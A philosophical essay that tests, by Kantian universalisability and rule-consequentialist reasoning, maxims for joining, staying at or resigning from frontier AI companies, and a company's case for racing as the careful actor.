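The maxim of taking a safety post to keep out a less careful person does better. If every careful researcher acted on it, careful people would fill the safety posts until the next candidate in line was careful too. Taking a post would then no longer keep out someone less careful, so the remaining careful people could work elsewhere. The maxim would no longer apply because its purpose had been achieved, which is not a contradiction, just as charity would not contradict itself by ending poverty.

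The maxim's weakness is that it applies to any company. A reckless company probably attracts less careful applicants, so the maxim would send good people to the worst companies first. If everyone followed it, no company would struggle to staff its safety team, however badly it behaved. A researcher who also wants companies to face some consequence for recklessness can't will that outcome, so for them the maxim fails in the will. It would even fail in conception if the guaranteed supply of staff encouraged companies to take more risk than the staff removed. One could add an exception for the worst companies, but then people would have to agree on which companies those are.

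The rule of taking the job while stating one's disagreements passes the universalisability test most easily. Ishual and Bagiński, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, point out that many people who join AI companies for the sake of safety think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment or extinction, and would prefer a ban. They want these people to say so publicly. In a related discussion, one participant saw a huge difference between a company admitting that AI is risky and a company asking the government to shut down every AI company, including itself. The participant had heard that elected officials notice when companies don't ask for this, and thought it would be a start if many researchers did. Another participant doubted that a handful of safety researchers would matter when famous scientists already say such things and the companies' chief executives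 don't. If that is right, the doubt is about a few researchers speaking out alone, and the plan would work better if everyone adopted it.

Companies might respond by refusing to hire their critics. The maxim would then fail in conception, because nobody could take a job this way if it were the normal way of taking one. Such refusals seem unlikely at present, since the companies are short of talent and at least one has hired Carlsmith. They would become more likely if many people stated the same strict conditions for leaving, which is also when those conditions would put the most pressure on the company.

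The maxim "Take the post because I am unusually trustworthy" is ambiguous. If it covers only people who really are unusually trustworthy, there is no contradiction, and it might be a good way to fill the posts. But people can act only on what they believe about their own trustworthiness, so in practice the maxim covers everyone who believes they are unusually trustworthy. If they all acted on it, the posts would go to the self-confident. Whether that is a contradiction in conception depends on whether the plan needs other people to accept the claim. A researcher who expects colleagues and the public to defer to their good character is like Kant's borrower, because nobody would believe the claim once everyone made it. A researcher who only wants to do careful work quietly can succeed however many others believe the same of themselves. The maxim may still fail in the will, since few people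 want everyone who trusts their own character to take charge of dangerous technology.

### If everyone who worries leaves

Ngo uses the idea of choosing for many people mainly as a reason not to join or stay, but his critics can use it as a reason to stay. The commenter who pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook and others would have carried on without the safety researchers imagined that, fifteen years ago, everyone worried about extinction had given up any work that might speed AI up. The commenter argued that no head of an AI company would now be on record as sharing the worry. People who warned senators would look like complete outsiders, and the companies would campaign against them. The worried researchers would have to solve alignment in theory, because looking closely at how the systems think and learn would count as capabilities work. Even if they managed it, the commenter saw no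 reason for the companies to listen.

In a later comment, the same person said that the people building AI need to feel some fear of getting it wrong, and accused the critics of using that fear to make the people who feel it resign. Another commenter then noticed that this argument relies on Ngo's own heuristic, because the claim is that the result would be worse if a great many people chose to leave than if they chose to stay.

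Both sides can use the heuristic because they universalise different maxims. If everyone able to build frontier AI followed the rule "don't build it", there would be no frontier AI. But the rule "leave if you are worried" applies only to the worried, so colleagues who see no danger can stay without breaking it. If everyone obeyed that rule, the companies would be run entirely by the unworried, as the commenter describes, so Ngo can't dismiss this outcome by saying that the others ought to obey too.

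His own history of the field offers a partial answer. If worried researchers drove much of the progress, the companies they left would be less careful but also slower. The commenter admitted to also assuming that success depends heavily on how careful the builders are, and that nobody is likely to stop AI from being built. Someone who rejects either assumption has less to fear from a mass departure. Another reply suggested that the heads of AI companies also want to survive, and might well adopt a convincing alignment plan from outsiders if it let them keep their power and enough people supported it.

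Ngo's own reply was that the community had been too quick to believe people who say they care about the risk. He wants to know whose concern reliably affects what they do. This changes the maxim again. If most of the worried staff behave just as their unworried colleagues would, a company loses little caution when they leave. It loses a lot if their concern changes how they behave, but Ngo has the least reason to criticise such people.

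The argument for staying can also be taken too far. In another discussion of these questions, one writer pointed out that if worried people should join AI companies so that someone there cares about the risk, the same reasoning would have them invest in AI start-ups and spend time in online groups for AI developers. The writer thought such reasons were real but varied a lot in strength, and wanted to judge each case separately. If every worried person followed the reasoning fully, nobody would be left to run the independent evaluators or lobby for regulation.

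### Resigning in protest

People already working at the companies face the same question. *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges them to quit and supplies a resignation email, while a September 2026 post is titled *Dear God, Please Do Not Resign In Protest*. The maxim in dispute is roughly "resign if you object", and whether it can be universalised depends on what the resignation is for.

Resigning to keep out of a wrong succeeds however many others do the same, but resigning for the rewards may not. *Do you work at an AI lab?* tells readers that people will see them as early heroes when there is a public uproar in a few months, and that anyone clever enough to work at a lab will easily find another job. Thousands of people can't all be early, so resigning mainly to be an early hero fails in conception. New jobs would also be harder to get if thousands of people were looking in the same month.

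Most people who resign in protest presumably hope to make AI less dangerous. In one exchange, an opponent of resigning argued that a worried employee's replacement is on average slightly less competent and a lot less worried, so the only real change is that the company becomes less aware of the risk. The opponent added that if many left, the companies would disclose less, cover up more problems and stop supporting regulation. The opponent guessed that if some worried researchers quit while most of the unworried stayed, AI would slow down by 1 per cent and the field's awareness of the danger would fall by 10 per cent. Nobody has measured either figure, but if they are roughly right, the rule "resign if you object" defeats its purpose.

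The other participant replied that this leaves out what people do after they resign. They could put the same effort into opposing the company, and Daniel Kokotajlo probably did more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have done by staying. This is a fair point about the maxim, since resigning to oppose the company is a different plan from just resigning. If every objector resigned and then opposed their company, the companies would face hundreds of well-informed critics. Whether that would make up for having no worried people left inside is an empirical question, and one example isn't enough to settle it. Reporters and politicians may have listened to Kokotajlo partly because so few others had done what he did.

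*They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* discusses a third option, staying but refusing harmful work until the company fires you. A commenter guessed that it usually wouldn't, because a company would rather sideline an awkward employee than create a martyr, and might be happy to have them do safety work instead. That is a good objection to one person's refusal, but it is weaker if every objector refuses, because a company can't sideline a large part of its staff without losing a lot of work. So this plan, like stating one's disagreements in public, would work better if everyone followed it, at least until companies learned to screen applicants for it.

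Another comment suggested that protests by current employees are notably more effective than protests by outsiders, and that loud resignations are more effective than either. If all the objectors resigned loudly, none would be left to protest as employees. It might therefore be best for some to stay and others to resign, but a rule that tells them all to do the same thing cannot produce that split.

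### Jobs that not everyone can take

Ordinary careers raise the same problem, since not everyone can be a doctor, yet becoming one is obviously permissible. Singer used a special restriction to exclude such cases from his generalisation argument, but a Kantian has to deal with them through the maxim.

O'Neill's account suggests that "become a doctor" is rarely anyone's whole maxim. A medical student may be acting on something like "do useful work that I'm good at", and would have trained for another profession if the country had plenty of doctors. Everyone can act on that maxim, though they will end up in different jobs. One could also include the shortage in the maxim, as in "become a doctor if there are too few". An AI safety researcher's version would be "join an AI company if too few careful people have".

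Herman gives an example of a harmless plan that can look self-defeating. Someone plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the neighbours are at church and the courts are empty. If all the neighbours did the same, the courts would be full and the plan would defeat its purpose, much as a false promise would. The player could just as well adopt the maxim "play when the courts are empty", which everyone can follow. A researcher who joins a company while relying on others to criticise it from outside can revise their maxim in the same way, by resolving to do whichever of the two jobs has too few people and to switch if the balance shifts.

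The lying borrower can add a condition too. He can resolve to make false promises only while most people keep theirs. If everyone adopted that maxim, lying would increase until trust began to fail and then level off, and some borrowers would still get their money. So adding a condition isn't enough to make a maxim acceptable. Unlike the tennis player's plan, the borrower's harms other people. Churchgoers lose nothing when someone uses an empty court, and doctors are glad that others farm, but lenders lose their money and honest borrowers find it harder to get a loan.

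Psychologists have found that people universalise in roughly this conditional way. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, asked adults about a man who wants to use a new, more effective fishing hook. The fish population will be fine if only a few people on the lake use the hook, but will collapse if many do. The researchers varied how many others wanted to use it, and people judged the man's choice less acceptable when many did, even though his hook would do no damage by itself. Children showed a similar pattern.

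Their explanation is that people imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to act this way. Suppose the fish in the lake can survive the use of up to seven new hooks. If three people want one, they can all feel free to use it and the fish will survive. If twenty want one and all feel free to use it, the fish won't survive. A person who pictured everyone on the lake using a new hook would object in both cases, while a person who considered only the effect of one hook would object in neither. Becoming a doctor is fine by the same reasoning, because most people who feel free to do it would rather do something else.

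If the fishing test is applied to AI jobs, it matters how many people want the job. A worried researcher with a role that nobody else would take can set the question aside more easily than one of several hundred applicants for a well-known safety team. But the experiments show how people judge, and people can judge badly. They also concern a man who wants more fish for himself. Someone who joins an AI company to protect everyone else is at least trying to do something different, and people might not judge them the same way.

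Another problem with "join if too few have" is that somebody has to decide how many is too few. In the invented example of 500 people with offers, ten joiners did the most good and twenty did none. If people decided one at a time, could see how many had already joined, and all knew the right number, they would stop at ten. But if 25 of them mistakenly thought the right number was twenty, people from that group would keep joining after the other 475 had stopped, until there were twenty joiners and all the benefit was gone. This would happen even though everybody sincerely followed the same maxim. Because the most enthusiastic people would decide the total, a better rule would be to join only if most of the others would agree that too few have, which requires asking them.

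In the discussion of Alexander's essay, one reader proposed universalising policies, which specify what to do in each situation, instead of single actions. Another replied that writing out all the conditions leads back to deontology, only more complicated than Jewish law. A complicated rule can still be a good one, but each added condition is a chance to tailor the rule to the choice someone prefers. The rule "join if too few have, you trained as a philosopher, and the job is to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave" fits Carlsmith and hardly anyone else. Its details may all be good reasons, since whether a job reduces risk does depend on the role and who fills it, but they would also be convenient for somebody who had already decided to join.

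### Three checks on a tailored maxim

One way to test a maxim is to imagine a rival saying it. Few people would accept "I am unusually trustworthy" from someone whose judgement they distrust. "I will state my disagreements and say when I would leave" is much easier to accept, because it gives a distrustful listener something to check. If a researcher at Anthropic thinks a careful person should take a safety job there, they should also accept that argument from a careful person joining a competitor, or be able to name a difference between the companies that the competitor's staff could recognise.

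The claim that someone is an exception to a rule is more credible when it is made about another person. A commenter on *What just happened?* felt that the world was better for Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, but said "oh god definitely no" to the average participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, doing governance work there. The commenter doubted that the average participant would notice how the company's incentives were changing them. This maxim is tailored to rare people and may be right, but it would be much less persuasive from a MATS participant who had just decided they were one of them.

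Another check is whether the researcher could act on the maxim openly. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their maxims cannot be made public. Someone who joins a company in order to sabotage it fails this check, because the company would never knowingly hire them. One commenter remarked that people who join the empire occasionally leak the invasion plans, but far more often help with the invasion. The commenter added that secret saboteurs make everyone else paranoid, a harm that grows with the number of saboteurs.

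Imagining publicity may not be enough. Paul Christiano has described a rule of thumb in which he pretends that choosing an option will make everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. Ngo thinks this can miss the problem. An employee might be comfortable with everyone knowing that they never criticise their employer, but the public doesn't actually know this, and takes the silence of thoughtful employees as a sign that nothing is wrong. An employee who wants to prevent that misreading has to tell people, as Carlsmith did.

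However, openness is a poor test of a maxim when the other side is murderous. Oskar Schindler could not have announced that he was running his factories inefficiently on purpose. A maxim that needs secrecy deserves suspicion, but a researcher might still defend it by explaining who must not find out and why they have no right to know.

The remaining check is whether the person keeps to the maxim when doing so means giving something up. An OpenAI researcher described a personal pledge that would forbid directly improving training from human feedback, or working on the "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant or the company's written specification of how its models should behave. They said they had never done such work at OpenAI despite many opportunities. That is better evidence of a real maxim than a statement of good intentions. But the researcher also admits to having studied how training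 from human feedback goes wrong, and had to decide that the pledge would allow this.

This check works only after the fact, and only if people have said in advance what they would do. Ngo complains that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's decision to start advancing the frontier. That would count heavily against any employees who had said they were joining on the condition that the company wouldn't do this. If they never stated a condition, an outsider can't tell whether they dropped their maxim when it became hard to follow or had been acting on a different one all along.

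## What the test requires when others break the rule

A maxim that would do a lot of good if everyone adopted it can be useless or dangerous when hardly anyone does. If nobody would work for a company whose systems might kill everyone, no such company could exist, and a researcher would have nothing to regret in refusing. But thousands of people have taken these jobs. Philosophers call this non-compliance, and disagree about whether you must still follow a rule that other people ignore.

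Scott Alexander works through the problem in *What Deontological Bars?*, published no later than 20 May 2026, when the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released a reading of it. He writes for "constraint consequentialists", who try to do as much good as they can without breaking a deontological bar, and asks where the bars come from. He proposes a formula, revises it to handle a case it gets wrong, and then has to revise it again.

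### From general laws to functioning norms

Alexander starts with "act as if your maxim would become a general law". This explains why nobody should assassinate even a very bad elected leader. Some gun owner always thinks the current leader's policies will kill thousands. If people acted on such beliefs, every leader would face constant assassination attempts, and the country would either crumble or turn into a security state. But the same rule seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, since there would be no more wars if every country did so. Disarming alone would be disastrous for Ukraine, and Alexander observes that most moral decisions are unilateral.

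Alexander therefore tries "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm". This formula lets Ukraine keep its army, because other countries have armies. In a world without armies, the first country to raise one would be doing wrong, because it would force the others to follow. The formula still forbids assassination wherever it is rare and the authorities punish it. But it fails on mild misinformation. Alexander wonders whether he could exaggerate the merits of a very effective charity on his blog so that readers give more. The internet clearly has no functioning norm against this, so the formula would let him do it, and he thinks a good theory shouldn't.

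His final version forbids anything that would be bad if universalised, unless the norm has failed and someone who kept it would be cooperating while an enemy defected. Ukraine qualifies for the exception because its enemies would keep their armies if it gave up its own. The blogger doesn't qualify, because although other bloggers may mislead their readers, they aren't targeting him, and he won't automatically lose by staying honest.

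Alexander then considers two camps in AI safety, the people who support the most responsible AI companies and the people who campaign for a pause. The norm against supporting AI companies looks thoroughly broken to him, given the size of the industry. He also can't find a group that is holding back from supporting the least responsible companies and that the first camp would be betraying. Critics of the pause campaign dislike the compromises of mass politics, such as alliances with populists, "vapid slogans" and open protests that violent people might join. Alexander thinks few norms work worse than one against mass politics. He is less comfortable here, though, because a campaign as scummy as the scummiest existing movement would break no norm and would still seem bad. He wonders whether the limit should be to do no worse than average, or no worse than one's actual opponents. He thinks neither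 camp is currently crossing such a limit.

Neither of those limits would hold for long if everyone used it. Suppose three movements score 2, 4 and 6 for dishonesty, so the average is 4. If the most honest one moves to 4, the average rises to about 4.7. The two at 4 can then get a little worse, which raises the average again, and so on until all three are close to 6. Matching one's opponents would bring all three to 6 in a single step.

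### The camp guard

Alexander notices that his reasoning has an ugly implication. Someone had run a Twitter poll asking whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to get away with being only 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would be slightly better off. The norm against being a guard has obviously failed in a country that has plenty of them, so the reasoning that excuses supporters of AI companies seems to excuse the guard too. He thinks turning the job down would require acting as if everyone would follow one's rule while knowing that they won't, but the same approach would require Ukraine to disarm.

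This admission follows from the rule about functioning norms. It doesn't follow from his final version, which requires an enemy as well as a broken norm. People who become guards aren't defecting against the man who stays at home, and he, like the honest blogger, doesn't lose a contest by holding back. So if it would be bad for everyone to take such jobs, the final version still forbids him to take one.

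The same seems true of AI researchers, which is a problem for Alexander's verdict. Engineers who join the companies aren't defecting against a researcher who declines. Alexander clears the supporters by asking whether they would be betraying someone who is holding back, but the exception in his rule depends on whether someone would take advantage of them if they held back. Read literally, the rule doesn't exempt the supporters.

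A supporter could answer that the researcher is in Ukraine's position, with the careless companies as the enemy. If careful people hold back, the careless companies win and everyone may die, including the researcher. But it would be strange for a moral rule to exempt self-defence but not the defence of others. A country that sent troops to defend a disarmed neighbour would have about as good an excuse as the neighbour itself. And if defending others counts, the guard can say he is protecting the prisoners from his colleagues, so the exception covers him again.

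Someone else's violation may free us from a duty towards the violator, but it does much less to free us from our duties to everyone else. Ukraine's army fires on soldiers who have invaded, whereas the guard beats prisoners who haven't broken the norm, and the dishonest blogger would be deceiving his readers rather than the rivals who provoked him. The distinction isn't clean, because wars of self-defence also kill civilians, and few people conclude that Ukraine should surrender. It still helps to separate some AI jobs from others. A researcher who tests finished models and warns the public about them is not obviously doing anything to bystanders. A researcher who brings a dangerous system closer, or a company that races to build one, exposes billions of people who have broken no norm to that danger, and a rival's recklessness doesn't make them fair targets.

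### How bad it has to get, and who decides

Alexander also worries about how much he would have to lose before breaking a norm was justified. He decides that it wouldn't be enough if less scrupulous bloggers left him with 10 per cent fewer subscribers, or his causes with 10 per cent fewer votes or donations. But he can't say what figure would be enough, and he doubts that any figure would make a forbidden act permissible. His doubt seems justified, since a lie wrongs the reader just as much when the liar's rivals are winning.

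It also matters who bears the consequences of keeping the rule. The essay ends with the "Early Christian Strategy" of doing the right thing every time, even if that means unilateral disarmament. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, a reader replied that this is easy to preach in a small sect with no effect on military policy, but very different when you are the state. A government that refuses to fight risks its citizens' lives, whereas an individual pacifist mainly risks his own. A researcher who turns down a job gives up a salary and some influence, which looks like the sect's position. But if the researcher would have made a catastrophe less likely, most of the harm from refusing falls on other people.

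Somebody also has to decide when a norm has stopped functioning, and Alexander expects that people who want to violate it will always find a sign that it has. He doesn't think the several recent attempts to assassinate Donald Trump, or even a successful one, would license Republicans to retaliate, but he is sure that some paranoid person would disagree. The only remedy he offers is common sense.

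With AI jobs, it isn't obvious whom to count. The companies' tens of thousands of employees are a small fraction of the world's engineers, most of whom have never considered the question. If the bar binds only people who believe the companies are dangerous, as *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs* argues, then the relevant group might be those people. Many of them have refused such jobs and many have not. It is also unclear whether people have broken a norm or there never was one. Someone who took a job in 2016 without hearing of any rule against it hasn't defected from anything, and it seems wrong to cite that person as proof that everyone else is free to join.

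Each person who acts on the belief that a norm has failed also helps to make it fail. Suppose each of 100 researchers will decide that the norm has failed, and join a company, once a certain number of the others have joined. One joins regardless, one joins after seeing one person do so, one after seeing two, and so on up to ninety-nine. All 100 end up joining. But if the researcher who needed to see one person join needs to see two instead, the first researcher still joins, nobody follows, and the other 99 keep the norm. The two groups look almost the same beforehand, so anyone who wants the norm to survive has a reason to be slow to conclude that it has failed.

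### Lying to the murderer at the door

Kant notoriously held that the duty not to lie applies even when others do wrong. In "On a Supposed Right to Lie" (1797), he says you may not lie even to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is in your house. He adds that if you say the victim is out, and the victim has in fact slipped away and the murderer meets and kills him in the street, you can justly be accused of causing the death. If you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house.

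Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that Kant's test of universal law permits lying to a murderer who hides his intentions, contrary to what Kant thought. A murderer who expects an honest answer must be hiding his intentions and must think the disguise is working. He would therefore believe the lie even if everyone always lied to disguised murderers and announced this policy in advance. The maxim doesn't defeat its purpose, and the murderer's own deception puts him in a "morally unprotected position".

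*Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes this, maintaining that the test of universal law does commit Kant to the wrongness of lying. Korsgaard herself also points out some odd limits to her argument. If the murderer openly states his purpose, the argument no longer applies, and you may only refuse to answer, unless he tries to force an answer out of you. The argument would also permit you to lie to a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find deserving people to give money to.

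Kant's formula of humanity, the requirement to treat people as ends, is stricter. Korsgaard reads it as ruling out any action that the other person could not possibly assent to. Nobody can assent to being deceived, because a person who knows about the deception and goes along with it is only pretending to believe the lie. On this reading, every lie fails the test, including a lie to a murderer, and so does all coercion.

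Korsgaard resolves the conflict by using the two formulas for different purposes. She takes the structure from John Rawls, who first works out what justice requires when everyone complies and conditions are favourable, and then asks what to do when this isn't so. In ordinary life we should live up to the formula of humanity, but when doing so would make us tools of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards. The test of universal law applies even then, so we may never do something that others in the same circumstances could not also do. Korsgaard finds a precedent in Kant's writings on war. Kant believed that the highest political good depends on peace, but he drew up laws of war, with peace as the long-term aim, rather than ask nations to adopt a simple pacifism that would make them easy victims. A Kantian can therefore accept that Ukraine may keep its army, while holding that there are limits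 on how it may fight.

This theory also improves on Alexander's search for a percentage. Korsgaard would measure the damage from keeping a rule against the ideal behind it. She rejects the common idea that a rule lapses when the consequences of keeping it are "very bad", because that doesn't specify how bad, and it is hard to say why slightly bad consequences wouldn't excuse a breach too. In Rawls's theory, a government can't restrict equal liberty just because liberty is inefficient, but it might do so if the inefficiency became bad enough to stop people from having any real liberty. By that standard, losing a tenth of one's subscribers is no excuse for misinformation, since honest discussion can survive the loss. Ukraine has a much better excuse for staying armed, because disarming unilaterally would not bring the peace that makes disarmament attractive.

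The camp guard is a harder case because universal law doesn't exclude him. If every decent person took a guard's job in order to be less brutal, the camps would be less brutal. The objection has to come from the formula of humanity, and he will reply that he may depart from it because he is dealing with evil. But the householder lies because the murderer is trying to use her honesty, and she would become his tool just by telling the truth as usual, whereas the guard becomes a tool only by taking the job. Korsgaard also thinks that Kant's priorities still guide us in evil circumstances, and they put justice ahead of the pursuit of good ends. Beating prisoners so that someone else won't beat them harder reverses that order. A guard who took the job to smuggle prisoners out would have a better case, and so would a safety researcher whose own work wronged nobody.

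Korsgaard thinks that even a justified departure from the ideal should leave some regret, because we still identify with the standard we had to break. So a researcher who reluctantly joins an AI company can consistently go on saying that nobody should have to do such work.

### Rules chosen for a better world

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit turned the problem of non-compliance into a general objection to moral theories that rely on imagined worlds. He complained that Kant's formula can require us to act in a certain way even when our acts would make things go very badly because other people aren't doing the same. Perl's *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* quotes this passage and notes that Parfit raised the same "ideal world" objection against rule consequentialists. If everyone followed the rule "never use violence", the world would be peaceful. A theory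 that picks rules by imagining that everyone accepts them would therefore require pacifism even of people facing killers.

Adding a condition to the rule, such as "be peaceful unless someone is violent first, and then defend yourself and others", doesn't solve the problem. In *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, Podgorski explains Parfit's objection to this repair. If everyone complies, nobody is violent first, so the second half of the rule never applies. The rule "be peaceful unless someone is violent first, and then kill as many people as you can" would produce the same peaceful world. Comparing worlds of perfect compliance therefore can't distinguish a sensible fallback from an insane one.

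A Kantian can do better, because a maxim includes the agent's circumstances, and those can include another person's violence. The Kantian can then test the fallback by itself, by imagining that everyone who is attacked kills as many people as possible to be safe. That plan defeats its purpose, since one assault would start a massacre and each new attack would start others. Defending oneself against the attacker doesn't have this problem. Korsgaard treats the murderer at the door similarly, by asking what would happen if everyone in that situation lied.

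Hooker's figure of 90 per cent acceptance is meant to avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) presents it as a compromise between planning for people who reject the rules and keeping the ideal that everyone should accept them. But it matters who the other 10 per cent are. Podgorski's example is a rule that the wealthiest tenth should donate half their income. The rule still raises a fortune if the poorest tenth reject it, but nothing if the wealthiest tenth do. An agreement among AI companies not to build superintelligence has the same weakness, because if nine companies out of ten accept it, the result depends on whether the tenth is far behind the others or leading them.

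Parfit looked for rules that would do best at every level of acceptance. Podgorski doubts that there are any, and he thinks testing rules at a lower level of acceptance doesn't solve the underlying problem. He imagines a device that makes life wonderful if 90 per cent of people follow the rule "do a jumping jack at noon", and another that destroys the universe if anyone does a jumping jack while fewer people follow it. When very few people follow the rule, a theory that judges rules by what would happen if 90 per cent followed them could still tell you to jump, even though jumping would destroy the universe. Podgorski thinks any theory that judges our acts by worlds we can't individually bring about faces this sort of objection. He includes Korsgaard's version of Kant's test, because such a device could determine whether a plan succeeds in the imagined world.

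He does allow reasons that come from what people are actually doing together. Driving the getaway car means taking part in a robbery, which is a reason not to drive it even if the robbery would go ahead anyway. A person can turn down the guard's job for the same reason, without pretending that the other guards will refuse too. So Alexander was wrong to think that only this pretence could rule the job out.

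Disarming alone is a different kind of act, because it contributes to a general peace that doesn't exist. Podgorski finds it much less clear that we have a reason to do our part when other people's failures make it futile. He discusses David Estlund's example of two doctors who are both needed for an operation but play golf instead, each knowing that the other won't turn up. If one of them had gone to the hospital, at best nothing would have happened, and at worst the patient would have come to harm. A researcher who refuses a job to help bring about a general refusal is like a doctor who turns up alone, and needs some reason to think that others will refuse too. The researcher doesn't need that reason if the aim is only to stay out of a wrong, like the driver who won't take part in the robbery.

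### Disarming when others will

The reader who wanted Alexander to universalise policies, not single actions, suggested something like "disarm when multilaterally possible", along with not escalating first and looking for ways to de-escalate. If every country followed this policy, they could all disarm, and Ukraine can follow it today without giving up its army. Applied to AI, the policy would be to hold back when enough others will, and to support any arrangement that makes this possible. It would still need a rule for what people may do in the meantime, and Parfit's murderous pacifist shows that this rule needs its own test.

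Another weakness of the policy is that everyone could follow the first part forever without disarming. Each country would correctly observe that the others still had armies. Allan Gibbard (1965) and Donald Regan (1980) found the same problem in consequentialism. Suppose two senior engineers can stop a dangerous project, but only by resigning together. If both resign, the outcome is worth 10. If both stay and restrain the project from inside, it is worth 6. If only one resigns, the other can't restrain the project alone, and the outcome is worth 0. When both stay, each is doing the best they can given the other's choice, because resigning alone would turn 6 into 0, but they still miss the outcome worth 10.

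The maxim "resign if the other will" doesn't solve this, since each engineer can wait for the other to act first. The reader's clause about de-escalation is therefore more important than it looks, because following it means doing something about the deadlock. One engineer could sign a promise to resign that takes effect only if the other signs too, and would lose very little if the other refused.

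### Whether a rule with enough exceptions is still a rule

Every condition that Alexander or his reader adds makes the rule easier to agree with and harder to distinguish from act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results. David Lyons made the classic argument for this worry in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). If stealing would do more good than not stealing in some case, then adding an exception for that case to the rule "don't steal" would produce better results, assuming everyone complied with the rules. The same is true of every other such case. Once all the exceptions are added, the rule forbids stealing only when something else would do more good, which is already the act consequentialist's view.

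A rule's exceptions can also depend on what other people do. In the earlier invented example of 500 researchers with job offers, a new recruit added 9.5 − *m* units of good when *m* others had already joined. With every useful exception included, the rule would be "join if fewer than ten others have". Marginal reasoning leads each researcher to the same choice, so a person who answers "what if everyone did that?" by adding enough conditions to the rule is asking the same question as someone who reasons marginally.

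The case of the two engineers is one reply to Lyons's argument. If both stay, each satisfies act consequentialism and they get 6, but the best rule for the pair requires both to resign, which gets 10. The two theories can therefore require different acts wherever the result of one person's choice depends on another's. Podgorski adds that Lyons's argument assumes that everyone complies. It shows that people who all follow the best rules will each be doing what has the best results, but not that following those rules has the best results when others break them. This doesn't help a rule consequentialist much, because when others break the rules, following them may require a pacifist to let killers carry on. If actual results can always override the rule, the theory collapses into act consequentialism, and if they can't, it may require an act that leads to disaster.

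Rule consequentialists usually reply that exceptions do harm of their own. They judge a rule by all the effects of people learning and accepting it, not only by whether people comply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people tempted to steal will easily believe that one of many exceptions applies, and others, knowing this, will feel less sure of their property. Complicated rules are also harder to teach. In its example, the more complicated of two codes would do 5 units more good once people had accepted it, but teaching it would take away 7 units, compared with 1 for the simpler code. The simpler code therefore does one unit more good overall, even though following it will sometimes mean passing up a beneficial theft.

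In AI safety, teaching may be the smaller problem, since many people in the field already read long essays about decision theory. Temptation is a bigger one. Nearly every applicant could believe that they meet both conditions of the rule "don't work for a company that may cause a catastrophe, unless others will do so anyway and you would be more careful than they are", and an outsider would struggle to check either. This favours a simple rule with few exceptions. But Hooker also wants his code to include a rule about avoiding disaster, which can override the others. That rule would rarely matter in cases of theft, but it would come up almost every time with AI, because the researcher who joins and the researcher who refuses both think they are helping to avoid a disaster. They would then be back to comparing their estimates of what each choice would do.

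## Racing because one is the careful actor

A frontier company can defend racing by appealing to disaster as easily as a researcher can defend taking a job there. Its leaders can agree that everyone would be safer if everyone went slower, but argue that they can't choose that outcome. They can argue that somebody will build powerful AI whatever they do, and that how dangerous it is will depend on how carefully its builders train, test and guard it. On this view, if careful people stay away from the frontier, less careful people will build the same technology.

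Anthropic gives this argument as its reason for existing. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls building a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. OpenAI began with a similar thought. In a May 2015 email that later came out in court, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

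In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive adds a way for one careful company to make its rivals safer too, which he calls the "race to the top". The company shows that responsible practices are affordable, publishes its methods, and relies on market pressure to get rivals to adopt them. Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. There is some evidence of this effect. In 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

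But a company can set an example without being in the lead. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races. That is a poor trade if, as he believes, even Anthropic's standards are far too low. The case for having a careful company in the industry is therefore stronger than the case for having it in the lead.

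Carlsmith could find no viable justification for trying to build superintelligence except that someone else might, and he takes that argument more seriously than many people who use it. If the only good reason to race is that others are racing, that reason no longer applies once they stop. A company that sincerely gives this reason should want the others to stop and be ready to stop with them.

### Each founder distrusted the last

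Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk and Altman started OpenAI the following year partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. In 2021, according to *Two Anthropics*, Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic on the theory that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reached the frontier. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI by then, founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023 as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google.

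Each founder could truthfully say that somebody else was already building the technology, and each new company made this truer for the next founder. The satirical post *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* urges Anthropic's worried staff to leave and start a safer company, with a non-profit board that can fire the chief executive, and insists that nobody has tried this before. In fact, OpenAI had such a board, and Anthropic began when worried staff left OpenAI. The satire is fair because anyone who accepts the argument for founding Anthropic needs some reason not to accept it again whenever Anthropic disappoints them.

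A reason might be that the field is now crowded, and each new company does more to speed up AI development than to make it safer. That may be right, but the founders of Anthropic and xAI could have given the same reason. If everyone who distrusted the leading company founded another, the number of racers would keep growing, and later founders would need to be much more careful than earlier ones to make up for it.

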